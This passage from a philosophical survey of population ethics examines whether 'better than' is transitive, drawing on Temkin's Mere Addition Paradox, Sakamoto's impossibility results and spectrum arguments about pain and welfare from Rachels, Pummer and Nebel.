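They start from the preference orderings that a person could reasonably have. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every such ordering, and almost better if it ranks higher in nearly all of them. In their example, four populations, each larger than the last, spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, the saxophonist Kenny G and the local army band respectively. In all the orderings, a larger audience can make up for slightly worse music, but not for a drop from music to muzak. The orderings differ on where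 muzak begins.

| Where muzak begins | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army band | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| Kenny G | Strauss | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| Strauss | Bach | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three orderings rank Strauss above Bach, two rank Kenny G above Strauss, and two rank the army band above Kenny G. But all three rank Bach above the army band. Two out of three is a loose standard for "almost", but a longer chain can meet a stricter one. With 101 populations, for each step along the chain, 99 percent of the orderings can rank the later population higher, even though all of them rank the first population above the last. So "almost better" is not transitive, even though "better" is. Our mistake is just that we confuse the two, which is easy to do.

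The explanation is attractive, but it doesn't remove the sharp breaks. Every complete ordering that puts Bach above the army band must contain a step at which a slight loss of quality outweighs any increase in numbers. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a reasonable person with a complete ordering has to put a break somewhere, though they think no particular break is compulsory.

The proposal also depends on the chain being long. The argument through A* has only two steps. If every permissible ordering prefers A to Z, none of them can accept both that A* is better than A and that Z is better than A*. The shares of orderings that accept each step therefore add up to at most 100 percent, so at least one step is accepted by no more than half of the orderings. That step is far from being a case of "almost better", and we still need another explanation of why it seems so plausible.

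### Whether "not worse" is enough

People who reject the Repugnant Conclusion may mean either of two things. They may mean that Z is not better than A, or that Z is worse. A critical range from 0 to 10 gives only the weaker result, because for any population of excellent lives there is some number of lives at 3 that is not worse. If Z horrifies you, being told that it is not worse than A will probably not satisfy you. (Whether it would also be permissible to choose Z is a further question.)

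The response to the Sadistic Conclusion has the same weakness. With this range, adding one life at −10 is unranked against adding 100 lives at 3, so adding the bad life is neither better nor worse. We could say that A is favoured to a high degree, since about 80 percent of the levels between 0 and 10 put it above Z. But that figure depends on where the range ends and on weighting all its levels equally, and there is no obvious reason to prefer those choices to others.

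Moving the range up gives the stronger result. With a range from 5 to 10, A is better than a population of any size at 3. But adding people at 3 then makes things worse at every level in the range, which violates Mere Addition. The view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding one life at −10 is definitely better than adding 100 lives at 3.

A single gap in the ranking is also not enough to preserve the judgment that A is better than Z. Suppose that A* is better than A, and that Z and A* are unranked. Since A is better than Z, transitivity makes A* better than Z, which contradicts their being unranked. If instead Z is better than A* and only A and A* are unranked, transitivity makes A better than A*, which is again a contradiction. Hájek and Rabinowicz credit the philosopher Toby Handfield with the general point that a chain of improvements needs at least two gaps if it is to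 end somewhere worse than it began. The argument through A* has just two steps, so both would have to be gaps. We would then lose both Dominance Addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, when it would be simpler to reject one of them outright.

### Avoiding both conclusions

Recent work in economics examines whether any ranking can avoid both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, uses the stronger sense of "avoid". This requires that some population of good lives be at least as good as any number of lives at some low positive level, and that adding good lives always be at least as good as adding bad ones. A critical range from 0 to 10 meets neither requirement.

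Sakamoto proves that no transitive ranking can meet both along with four other conditions, even if it is incomplete:

- **Minimal Equity:** Sharing the same total welfare equally is at least as good as any other distribution among the same number of people.
- **Minimal Increasing:** If everyone in a population is equally well off, raising them all to a higher equal level is better.
- **Extended Continuity:** If a population is at least as good as others whose welfare levels come ever closer to certain values, it is at least as good as one with exactly those values. The same holds for "at most as good as".
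- **Monotonicity for the Addition of Zero Well-being:** Adding one life at zero is not a loss overall if the existing people gain enough.

A version of the proof with our numbers starts by assuming that raising everyone in A from 100 to 200 makes up for adding one life at zero. Lives just above zero and lives just below it both approach zero, so the requirement about good and bad lives, together with continuity, makes adding one life at zero exactly as good as adding any number of them. The same raise therefore makes up for adding 99,000 lives at zero. Sharing the welfare equally then puts 100,000 people at 2, and Z, with the same number at 3, is better still. So Z is better than A, and the same reasoning works for any excellent population and any low level.

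A ranking can avoid both conclusions if it gives up one of the last two conditions. Sakamoto's first example gives up Monotonicity. It adds a total that can't exceed some limit to a kind of geometric mean, which falls to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or lower. Adding one neutral life to a world of trillions of wonderful lives would therefore destroy much of its value, however much everyone else gained. Sakamoto's second example gives up Extended Continuity. It ranks populations by their bad lives and uses good lives only to break ties, so one life just below zero outweighs any amount of happiness. Sakamoto considers both rankings unacceptable.

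Slightly stronger requirements bring the impossibility back. One is that adding a better group of people must always be at least as good as adding a worse group. The other is that there must be no welfare level such that enough people just above it would be better than any given population. No complete, transitive ranking can satisfy both requirements together with Extended Continuity, Minimal Equity, the principle that it is better if someone gains and nobody loses, and the assumption that at least one population has a critical level. Sakamoto sees two reasonable responses. Critical-level views keep the idea that the value of an added group does not depend on who else exists, and accept that enough lives just above the critical level can be better than any given population. Other theories drop that independence, so whether adding a group is good can depend on people whom the addition does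 not affect.

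## Temkin's case that goodness depends on the comparison

To keep transitivity, we have to give up some principle that many people find obvious. In *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, the American philosopher Larry Temkin (1987) argued that Parfit's own assumptions seem to lead to the radical conclusion that "better than", all things considered, is not transitive, because different considerations matter in different comparisons. If that is right, our judgments about A, A+ and Z may all be correct, although no single ordering contains them all.

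### The three comparisons

Suppose that the 1,000 people in A also exist in A+ and Z, and that the same 99,000 others exist in both A+ and Z.

A+ has higher total welfare than A, but it is very unequal, and its worst-off people are at 1 while everyone in A is at 100. Normally both facts would count against an outcome. But choosing A would not give the people at 1 better lives, because they would never exist. Temkin takes from Parfit the idea that inequality is no objection when it comes from mere addition, and extends it to our concern for the worst-off. Without those objections, A+ is not worse than A, and may be better.

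When A+ is compared with Z, the people at welfare level 1 in A+ do have a better alternative, because they exist in Z at level 3. Equality and concern for the worst-off now favour Z, as does total welfare. The loss of the best things in life counts against Z, but most people think Z is still better.

A and Z are both perfectly equal, so equality gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. Z has more total welfare, but A seems better because the original thousand would lose nearly everything in a move from A to Z, while the 99,000 others would not be deprived of anything if they never existed.

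The inequality in A+ therefore counts when the alternative is Z but not when it is A. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose A is worth 50 points, Z is worth 40, and A+ is worth 55, minus 25 whenever its inequality counts.

| Comparison | Scores | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 50 and 55 | A+ |
| A+ and Z | 30 and 40 | Z |
| A and Z | 50 and 40 | A |

If A+ had the same score in every comparison, we would lose one of these judgments. At 55 it would be better than Z, and at 30 it would be worse than A. Persson (2014) explains the paradox in much the same way in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*.

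The circle also depends on inequality being a serious fault. A deduction of less than 15 points for inequality would leave A+ better than Z. So someone who cares little about equality needs another reason to prefer Z to A+. That reason can't simply be Z's higher total, because a higher total would also make Z better than A.

Dancy (2005) raises a further doubt in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, pointing out that Temkin conflates the idea that inequality is harmless if it came about in a certain way with the idea that it is harmless compared with certain alternatives. They are easy to confuse here because A is both the starting point for A+ and the alternative to it. But if the inequality is harmless because of its history, it is just as harmless when we compare A+ with Z. A+ then keeps its 55 points, so only the second idea threatens transitivity. Dancy thinks that many of Temkin's later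 examples are about where an outcome came from or who is in it, and that a defender of transitivity can allow both to matter.

### Two views of goodness

Temkin later developed the argument into a contrast between two general views of goodness, in his book *Rethinking the Good* (2012) and in a shorter article with the same main title (2014).

On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what is in it. Calculating its goodness may be complicated, since equality, freedom and welfare might affect one another's importance, but we can do it without looking at any other outcome. The result is a score, or a range of scores if goodness is imprecise. The total, average and critical-level views all work like this.

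Transitivity follows because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. If X scores higher than Y, and Y scores higher than Z, then X scores higher than Z. Two other familiar principles also follow. Whether X is better than Y can't depend on any third option, and if X and Y are equally good, they compare the same way with everything else.

On the Essentially Comparative View, which considerations matter, or how much they matter, can depend on the alternative. We can write V(X|Y) for the value of X when we compare it with Y. Then X is better than Y if V(X|Y) is higher than V(Y|X), and Y is better than Z if V(Y|Z) is higher than V(Z|Y). These inequalities imply nothing about V(X|Z) or V(Z|X), the two numbers we need to compare X with Z, so the proof of transitivity fails.

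Transitivity can still hold when goodness depends on the comparison. If the inequality in A+ lowered its score by only 5 points, that score would still depend on the comparison, but A+ would be better than A, A better than Z, and A+ better than Z. As Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, comparative value allows transitivity to fail but is not enough to make it fail.

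### Making people happy

Besides equality, Temkin uses the example of a view many people hold, that morality is about making people happy, not about creating happy people. He turns this into the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, if people will exist whatever we do, we should make them as well off as possible. We should ignore people whose existence depends on our choice, except to avoid harming them. Such a person is harmed only if they would have been better off in some other available outcome.

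In Temkin's main illustration, ten billion people live on one planet at a welfare level of 1,000 and could bring ten billion others into existence on another planet.

| Outcome | Existing people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 1,100 | Group C at 800 |
| 3 | 800 | Group C at 1,100 |
| 4 | 800 | Group D at 1,100 |

Outcomes 2 and 3 seem equally good, because the same people exist in both and the two groups have swapped places. Outcomes 3 and 4 also seem equally good. But outcome 2 seems better than outcome 4, because the existing people are 300 points better off and nobody in group C has a better alternative in outcome 4. So "equally good" is not transitive here. "Better than" is not transitive here either, because outcome 2 is better than outcome 1 and outcome 1 is better than outcome 3, yet outcomes 2 and 3 are equally good.

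Outcomes 2, 3 and 4 have the same total and the same average, so the total view and the average view both rank them as equally good. Someone who holds either view will deny that outcome 2 is better than outcome 4. One could also reply that the existing people are permitted to favour themselves when they choose, but that this permission doesn't make the outcome they favour better.

Temkin admits that the Narrow Person-Affecting View gives the wrong answer in some cases. If Parfit's 14-year-old girl has a child now, she does not harm that child, so the view can't explain why it would be better to wait. Temkin still thinks the view is plausible in a large range of other cases. *Rethinking the person-affecting principle* (Ross 2015) finds serious problems in all of Temkin's formulations and offers a replacement, but argues that we could accept the improved view without rejecting transitivity.

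Temkin also uses an example with infinitely many people. In each of the worlds P, Q and R, one person lives at −1, another at −2, another at −3, and so on without end. Nobody in P exists in Q or R, so P seems exactly as good as each of them. But everyone in R also exists in Q, where they are ten points worse off, and Q contains ten more people with bad lives. It is hard to deny that R is better than Q.

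This example is harder to dismiss than the planets example, because R is better for every person. But it requires infinite populations. If two finite populations have identical lists of welfare levels, they have the same total, so one can't contain the same people as the other, all at lower levels. Infinite populations also cause problems for principles unrelated to transitivity, and we may not want to revise our views about A and Z because of them.

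### When transitivity does not apply

Temkin calls a relation "nontransitive" in two situations, as Bosco (2020) explains in *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*. In the first, a single relation holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, but not between X and Z. In the second, no single relation connects all three, so the question of transitivity doesn't arise. For example, if Tom is taller than Dick and Dick is heavier than Harry, nothing follows about how Tom and Harry compare, but nobody would call this a counterexample to the transitivity of "taller than".

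It is not obvious which of these describes A, A+ and Z. Handfield makes the menu explicit:

- When only A and A+ are available, A+ is better than A.
- When only A+ and Z are available, Z is better than A+.
- When only A and Z are available, A is better than Z.

Each of the three judgments concerns a different menu, so they are compatible with the rule that "better than" is transitive on any one menu. But we can also define a single relation, "better when these are the only two options", and the three judgments make that relation cyclic. Whether transitivity fails or doesn't apply therefore depends on which relation we mean by "better than".

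Temkin thinks the two possibilities cause similar practical and theoretical difficulties. Either way, we can no longer infer how Z compares with A from learning that A+ is better than A and that Z is better than A+. Handfield thinks Temkin overrates this kind of inference. He thinks it matters more that transitivity on a fixed menu guarantees at least one option that is not worse than any other.

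But letting the menu affect betterness raises its own problem, because adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose that A is the best outcome when A, A+ and Z are all available. Then A is better than A+ on that menu, although A+ is better than A when Z is unavailable.

### What Temkin claims now

For many years, Temkin said we should conclude from arguments like these that "better than" is not transitive. He now considers that claim too strong. He says he has produced a series of impossibility arguments, in which transitivity is one premise among several. They show that we have to give up a premise, possibly transitivity, but not which one. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who lets one drop, can't bear to lose it, and catches it by letting go of another.

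The change brings Temkin closer to the other writers on impossibility theorems. In the case of A, A+ and Z, we could still reject Mere Addition or accept that Z is better than A. The same choice arises in Temkin's examples about long chains of pains and pleasures. Richard Kraut's review of *Rethinking the Good* also stresses that Temkin says only that we might have to reject transitivity, not that we should.

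This limits what we can do with Temkin's work. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* (Yeoh, 2025) uses it against longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of our most important moral tasks. Yeoh argues that much longtermist reasoning assumes we can rank all possible futures on a single, transitive scale of welfare. Temkin's arguments challenge that assumption, but a longtermist who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can keep the scale and drop a different premise.

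### Whether "better" is transitive by definition

Many philosophers think we cannot give up transitivity. Broome holds that it is part of the meaning of comparatives. On his view, being better means having more goodness, just as being heavier means having more weight. Someone who says that X is better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X would be misusing "better", just as someone who ranked three weights in this way would be misusing "heavier".

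Temkin replies that Broome may use "better" in that way if he likes, but that another sense matters more, in which X is better than Y if, from an impartial point of view, there is most reason to rank X as more desirable, given everything relevant to comparing those two. Whether this relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are like, so we can't settle it by definition. It is transitive if the Internal Aspects View is true, but may not be if some of our ideals are essentially comparative.

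Kraut goes further than Temkin here. His example is a league of three baseball teams. The first always beats the second because of its pitching, the second always beats the third because of its batting, and the third always beats the first because of its strategy. Kraut thinks there is a lot to be said for calling each team better than the one it always beats. If so, we should not be certain in advance that every ranking is transitive. But many people would say that the teams beat each other in a circle and that none of the three is better overall, as Broome would expect.

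Bosco defends the link between "better" and "more goodness" with an example about volume. Someone who can't calculate volumes could compare two square prisms of the same height by the length of their bases, two objects made of the same material by their weight, and two waterproof objects by how much water they displace. The relevant factor changes from pair to pair, but "has a greater volume than" is still transitive because each factor is a guide to the same quantity. Goodness could likewise be a single quantity, even if the factors relevant to comparing it change from pair to pair.

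The example shows that transitivity isn't refuted just because the relevant factors change from one comparison to the next. It doesn't show that goodness is a single quantity, which Temkin doubts. But if our three ways of measuring volume gave circular results, we would conclude that one of the measurements was wrong. This suggests that a defender of transitivity could likewise conclude that one of the judgments about A, A+ and Z is wrong.

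### Richer descriptions of outcomes

Handfield reports a suggestion from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve that if the alternatives matter, perhaps we should include them in our description of each outcome. "A+ when A was the alternative" and "A+ when Z was the alternative" then become two different outcomes, and one can be better than the other. The three judgments now concern six different outcomes, and because no two judgments share an outcome, they cannot violate transitivity.

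Temkin objects that we would lose the inferences that made transitivity useful, which is also his objection to the idea that transitivity does not apply. Suppose you have decided that apples are better than bananas and bananas are better than carrots. If someone then offers you apples or carrots, your earlier decisions don't help, because these are not the apples and carrots you compared with bananas. Voorhoeve, like Handfield, thinks this loss is smaller than Temkin supposes.

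This method could also remove any circle, including one that plainly resulted from confusion, so it protects transitivity partly by making it rule out very little. In addition, a population axiology ranks populations by how many people they contain and how well off those people are. On the richer descriptions, A+ itself has no place in that ranking, so we still don't know how it compares with A and Z.

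### Whether the examples justify the price

Someone can agree with Temkin that these beliefs conflict and still think that transitivity should be the last one given up. Kagan (2015), in *The Costs of Transitivity*, accepts the conflict but says that most of Temkin's examples don't incline him to deny transitivity. The exception is an example involving infinity, which he finds particularly troubling.

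Temkin and Kagan disagree about how much confidence each premise deserves. Kagan's argument does not refute Temkin's present position, which leaves little to refute. Temkin says that people are deeply divided about which premise to reject, and he expects no agreement for years to come. Kagan's view seems reasonable for A, A+ and Z, where Mere Addition was open to doubt before anyone questioned transitivity.

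Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, more sceptically concludes that our intuitions are chaotic and inconsistent. If so, we shouldn't redesign "better than" to fit them all. Horta adds that this is a problem for a moral realist like Temkin, because it casts doubt on the idea that intuitions track a moral reality independent of our preferences. But the same doubt would apply to the intuition that "better than" is transitive.

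### Complexity instead of context

Temkin and most of his critics agree that transitivity holds if an outcome's value is the same in every comparison. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that it can still fail. The proof of transitivity from the Internal Aspects View also assumes that values lie on a single scale, like numbers on a line. If an outcome's value is a list of numbers, a fixed rule for comparing lists can produce a cycle, much as majority voting can.

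Muñoz gives an example with three possible people:

| Outcome | Alan | Betty | Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | does not exist | 5 |
| Y | 5 | 20 | does not exist |
| W | does not exist | 5 | 20 |

As in the case of Ann and Ben, the rule ignores anyone who is missing from either outcome, so only one person counts in each comparison. X is better than Y because of Alan, Y is better than W because of Betty, and W is better than X because of Chico. Each outcome has the same list of values in every comparison, so the circle comes from the rule.

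A similar rule, which compares two populations by adding up the welfare of only those who exist in both, reproduces the argument through A*. If the original thousand people again exist in every outcome, A* is better than A by 101,000 to 100,000, Z is better than A* by 300,000 to 200,000, and A is better than Z by 100,000 to 3,000. The rule produces this circle without appealing to equality. But if Z contained entirely different people, the rule couldn't rank A and Z, though most people would still think A was better.

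Muñoz treats Temkin's best-known everyday example in the same way. Temkin was deciding whether to install a fireplace. A double-sided one for $1,100 seemed better than a single-sided one for $800, since the extra comfort was worth $300. The single-sided one seemed better than nothing. But nothing seemed better than spending $1,100 on a fireplace he would rarely use. On Muñoz's analysis, each option has a fixed cost and a fixed level of comfort, and the more comfortable option ranks higher unless the difference in cost is very large. Kraut's simpler explanation is that Temkin didn't know how much he would use or enjoy the fireplaces.

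We could describe Muñoz's cases in Temkin's terms by saying that Betty's welfare is part of Y's value when we compare Y with W, but not when we compare it with X. Muñoz admits that this description and his own may differ only in notation. He prefers fixed lists because Y is good for Betty whatever the alternative is, and a theory of value should record that. The choice of description doesn't affect whether there is a circle, but it does affect what a defender of transitivity has to prove. They need to show both that value doesn't depend on context and that the different kinds of value combine on a single scale.

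Persson had already looked for a source of nontransitivity inside outcomes. He accepts Temkin's explanation of the Mere Addition Paradox, where we can name the consideration that is relevant to some comparisons but not others. He is less convinced by it in a sequence where each population is simply larger and slightly worse off than the one before, because numbers and quality of life seem to matter in every comparison. Persson suspects that Temkin infers a change in the relevant considerations only because transitivity appears to fail.

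Persson proposes instead that small differences, like grains of sugar in coffee, can have no effect on value individually but a real effect together. On this view, "equally bad" is not transitive, even for simple pains. Persson argues that the same imprecision makes "better than" nontransitive.

Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, answers that this version of the Internal Aspects View loses many of the features of practical reasoning that make people want an Internal Aspects View. The same answer applies to Muñoz's lists, which also prevent us from inferring how X compares with W from how each compares with Y. But it does not support the claim that nontransitivity must come from context, and Temkin accepts in the same reply that Persson's view is compatible with the main arguments of his own book.

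## Spectrum arguments against transitivity

Temkin's explanation of A, A+ and Z relies on inequality, which matters in some comparisons but not in others. Stuart Rachels devised an argument against transitivity in which the same two considerations, intensity and duration, matter in every comparison. *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (Rachels 1998) starts with a year of excruciating agony. The next pain is slightly milder but lasts 100 years, the one after that is milder still but lasts 10,000 years, and so on. After 25 steps the pain is very mild but lasts 10⁵⁰ years. Each step seems to make things worse, because a slight drop in intensity hardly makes up for a hundredfold increase in duration. Yet the mild pain at the end seems better than the agony at the start.

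Temkin published a similar example in 1996, crediting Rachels with the original. It begins with two years of torture, doubles the duration at each step and ends with the discomfort of a hangnail. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* (2005) traces the structure of both examples back at least to the economist Roy Harrod in 1936, although Harrod did not conclude that "better than" is not transitive.

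The argument rests on three claims:

- **Trade-offs:** Any pain is better than one that is only slightly less intense but lasts much longer.
- **Spectrum:** There is a series of distinguishable pains that runs from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
- **No hangnails for torture:** Very mild discomfort, however long it lasts, is better than years of extreme pain.

To see how they conflict, we can assign torture an intensity of 100 and a hangnail an intensity of 1. Each step lowers the intensity by one point and doubles the duration. To keep other things equal, we assume that all the lives are the same length and that each person is unconscious when not in pain.

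| Intensity | Years | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 99 | 4 | 396 |
| 98 | 8 | 784 |
| 97 | 16 | 1,552 |
| … | … | … |
| 1 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The first two claims imply that each pain is worse than the one before it. If "better than" is transitive, then the hangnail is worse than the torture, which contradicts the third claim.

Multiplying intensity by duration supports every step but makes the hangnail far worse than the torture. Someone who accepts all three claims could instead use the product when two intensities are within 50 points of each other, and otherwise count the more intense pain as worse. This rule makes the ranking circular. Rachels judges in roughly this way on the grounds that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind, even though each pain differs from its neighbour only in degree. The rule assigns each pain the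 same intensity and duration in every comparison, so it also fits Muñoz's view that transitivity can fail without any change in an outcome's value.

These durations are absurdly long, and the seventh pain in Rachels's series already lasts a trillion years. Knapp warns in *Trading Quality for Quantity* that ignoring the examples would still be a mistake. Parfit's defence of imaginary cases also applies here, because a general claim about what is better must hold even in cases that will never happen.

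### From pains to populations

The population version, which Hájek and Rabinowicz call the Continuum Argument, replaces intensity with quality of life and duration with number of people. Compare A, which has 1,000 people at welfare 100, with a population of 2,000 people at 99. The larger population seems better. Similarly, 4,000 people at 98 seems better than 2,000 at 99. After 97 such steps, there are about 1.6 × 10³² people at welfare 3. This is a much larger version of Z, and many people think A is better.

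The argument through A* adds people to A and then redistributes welfare. The longer chain requires only that enough extra people can make up for a slight loss in quality of life. It uses neither Mere Addition nor Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, because everyone within each population is equally well off and neighbouring populations need not share any members.

Views that reject Mere Addition have to break this chain somewhere else. The average view rejects the first step, because average welfare falls from 100 to 99. On a critical-level view with the level set at 5, the first step is an improvement, because it raises total value from 95,000 to 188,000. Later steps are also improvements if the population grows enough, until welfare falls from 6 to 5. No number of people at 5 can make up for that drop, because each adds no value.

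With a long chain, defenders of transitivity can more easily say that some steps are imprecise or only "almost" improvements. Persson pointed out that Temkin's explanation is less convincing for chains like this. Rachels's idea about differences in kind fits them better. Lives at 100 and 99 contain much the same good things, while lives at 3 may have lost the best of them.

The pain version concerns a single person, so nobody can object that the people who benefit might never have existed. This makes it a cleaner test of transitivity, though it has no bearing on whether adding people is good.

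Rachels applied the denial of transitivity to Parfit's problems in two later papers. *A Set of Solutions to Parfit's Problems* (2001) states general principles that the pain example had left implicit. Carlson notes that it also contains a seemingly different kind of example, which he groups with those in Temkin's article on the Mere Addition Paradox. If "better than" is not transitive, we can accept every step towards Z and still say that A is better than Z, and Ng's argument that Theory X is impossible fails.

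Anyone who accepts every step of a spectrum argument must accept either that the end of the chain is better than A or that "better than" is not transitive. Rachels calls this "A Repugnant But Forced Choice" in the subtitle of *Repugnance or Intransitivity* (2004). Most replies to spectrum arguments therefore look for a step to reject.

### Steps that shrink

Binmore and Voorhoeve argued in *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox* (2003) that the three claims may be consistent with transitivity. In Zeno's paradox, Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved a little further on. Similarly, each pain in a series can be milder than the one before without any of them being mild.

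Suppose torture has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail an intensity of 1, and each step covers one percent of the remaining distance between them. The intensities are then 100, 99.01, about 98.03 and so on. After a thousand steps the intensity is still slightly above 1.004, and no finite number of steps brings it down to 1.

The following transitive ranking fits this series. Every pain with an intensity above 1 gets a score of (intensity − 1) × years, where a higher score is worse. Pains at 1 or below are always better than pains above 1, and we rank them among themselves by intensity × years. Each pain in the series is then worse than the one before if it lasts twice as long, yet no hangnail, however long it lasts, is as bad as torture. On one reading, all three claims are true.

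Carlson shows that the argument depends on how we read the trade-offs claim. On the weaker reading, for every pain there is some small reduction in intensity that extra duration can outweigh, and the reduction can be smaller for milder pains. On the stronger reading, the same fixed reduction works for every pain. If that reduction is one point, it takes 99 steps to get from torture to a hangnail. The ranking above violates the stronger claim at the last step, because no length of pain at 1 is as bad as a minute of pain at 2.

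Carlson finds the stronger reading just as plausible as the weaker one. In any case, people probably can't distinguish infinitely many intensities of pain, so a series of distinguishable pains would have to end. Temkin can also avoid general claims by pointing to a particular series in which each step seems worse. In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer (2017) suggests another way to make the steps smaller, which is to replace only one percent of the more intense pain at a time with a much longer period of slightly milder pain.

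These repairs make the argument valid but do not show that its premises are true. A defender of transitivity can still reject the stronger trade-offs claim, but must then either identify at least one equal-sized step at which extra duration stops being enough or explain why they don't need to identify one.

### The sorites comparison

Many philosophers suspect that the argument is a version of the sorites paradox, which relies on vague words. Pummer includes Qizilbash, for *Transitivity and Vagueness* (2005), among those who have raised this or a very similar objection. In a standard example of the paradox, a head with plenty of hair is not bald, and removing one hair never makes someone bald. Repeating this reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that a head with a single hair is not bald.

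A sorites can also involve two dimensions. Suppose each step makes someone's hair cover slightly less of their head but adds a great many hairs. If the person wasn't bald before a step, it seems they aren't bald after it. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagines the end of such a series as a head that is bare except for an extremely dense ponytail growing from one square inch at the back.

The hair argument closely resembles trading intensity for duration, but it repeatedly applies one description, "not bald", to different heads. The pain argument instead compares each pain with its neighbour, and relies on transitivity to connect the first pain with the last. Pummer therefore agrees with Temkin that the pain argument is not a genuine sorites. Friedman (2009), in *Intransitive Ethics*, likewise answers the charge that such arguments are "merely" sorites arguments, and maintains that any minimally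 plausible ethical theory generates intransitive preferences.

The spectrum argument's conclusion is also less absurd than the sorites conclusion that a head with one hair isn't bald, which nobody who understands the word "bald" could believe. Plenty of people who understand "worse" believe that enough mild discomfort would be worse than two years of torture. They usually say, as Huemer did about Z, that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. So even if the argument resembles a sorites, the best response might be to accept its conclusion.

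Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, casts doubt on the steps instead. When two options are similar in one respect and very different in another, people often consider only the second. This shortcut would lead us to judge neighbouring pains by duration alone. When we compare torture with a hangnail, the intensities differ greatly, so we take them into account, and our preferences can form a cycle. Voorhoeve concludes that we should be suspicious of these preferences because they may result from bias.

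The explanation is plausible, but a shortcut can still give the right answer. Ignoring a small difference in intensity is a mistake only if that difference outweighs an enormous difference in duration, and it is hard to see why it ever would.

### Hypersensitivity

Pummer uses "hypersensitivity" for the view that a slight difference in intensity can matter more than any difference in duration. Someone is committed to this view if they accept the spectrum, keep transitivity and deny that a hangnail could ever be worse than torture.

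One way to arrive at this view is to put a limit on how bad extra duration can be. Suppose that pain at some intensity never counts for more than 1,000 points, however long it lasts, and that after a million years it already counts for 999.99. Making it last a trillion years then adds less than 0.01. Pummer uses an example of Hare's to show how strange this is. You can choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

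| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | You die at once | You suffer for a million years, then die |
| Second gamble | You eat a candy bar, then die | You suffer for a trillion years, then die |

If the candy bar is worth one point, the second gamble is better, because an even chance of gaining one point outweighs an even chance of losing less than 0.01. But almost everyone would choose the first gamble.

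Alternatively, extra duration could add to a pain's badness without limit, while some tiny difference in intensity outweighed any amount of extra duration. Pummer thinks this view is fanatical about intensity. He finds it only slightly better to say that the two pains are on a par, so that the longer one is merely not worse.

So far this favours Temkin and Rachels, who don't have to reject any of the trade-offs. But Pummer argues that they face the same problem, because there is a version of the argument that doesn't use transitivity. It compares every pain with the same two years of torture:

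1. Three years of torture are worse than two years of torture.
2. If some length of pain at one intensity is worse than two years of torture, then some length of slightly milder pain is also worse than two years of torture.
3. Therefore, some length of hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

With our numbers, we get from line 1 to line 3 by applying line 2 a total of 99 times. This argument is a sorites, since "worse than two years of torture" plays the same role as "not bald" in the standard example about baldness.

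To avoid line 3, opponents of transitivity have to reject line 2 at some step. Under the rule with a 50-point cut-off, for example, five years at intensity 50 are worse than two years at 100, because 250 is more than 200. Six years at 49 are worse than five years at 50, because 294 is more than 250. But even a trillion years at 49 are better than two years at 100, because those intensities are 51 points apart. A single point of intensity therefore matters more than a trillion years, which is hypersensitivity again.

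Pummer thinks it would be very odd for extra duration to make up for a slight difference in intensity when we compare two pains directly, but not when we compare each of them with torture. If he is right, the three original claims are implausible together even before we consider transitivity, and their conflict with it is at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

One could object that line 2 just restates transitivity. Line 2 does follow from transitivity and the trade-offs claim, so someone who doubts transitivity may also doubt line 2. Pummer replies that line 2 covers only pains of nearly equal intensity, and that its appeal comes from the idea that we should treat like cases alike. The Essentially Comparative View allows both line 2 and transitivity to be false, but Temkin still finds transitivity plausible in itself.

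Temkin and Rachels could also say that there is no exact point at which a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, so we shouldn't expect a particular intensity at which line 2 fails. That is reasonable, but a defender of transitivity can say the same about where the trade-offs fail. If vagueness makes hypersensitivity acceptable, it does so for both sides, and the argument against transitivity is much weaker.

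### Mixing good and bad experiences

A circle of pains might be tolerable if we could still tell good outcomes from bad ones. We might not know which pain on the spectrum to choose (a problem for a later section), but we would at least know to choose a pleasure instead of any of them. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, argues that opponents of transitivity can't rely even on this. The argument uses two principles:

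- **Badness principle:** Anything worse than something bad is itself bad.
- **Goodness principle:** Anything better than something good is itself good.

Nebel begins with a life that contains a year of agony and three years of ecstasy, and assumes that these balance, so the life is neutral overall. (Anyone who disagrees can change the amounts.) Each subsequent life has the same ecstasy as the one before, but its pain lasts twice as long and is slightly milder. The fourth life has eight years of severe pain and seems clearly bad. Each life after it seems worse than the one before, so by the badness principle these later lives are all bad, including the last, which has about 34 million years of mild pain. But if agony is worse than any amount of mild pain, the first life is worse than the last. The first life must then be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

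Without using transitivity, this reasoning shows that if some outcomes form a circle of betterness, the badness principle implies that either all of them are bad or none are. The goodness principle leads to a similar result when we keep the agony the same and make the pleasure longer and milder.

Nebel's most compelling example changes both the pleasure and the pain:

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
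| First | About 101 million years, very mild | 1 year of agony |
| Second | About 50 million years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | … | … |
| Last | 3 years of ecstasy | About 34 million years, very mild |

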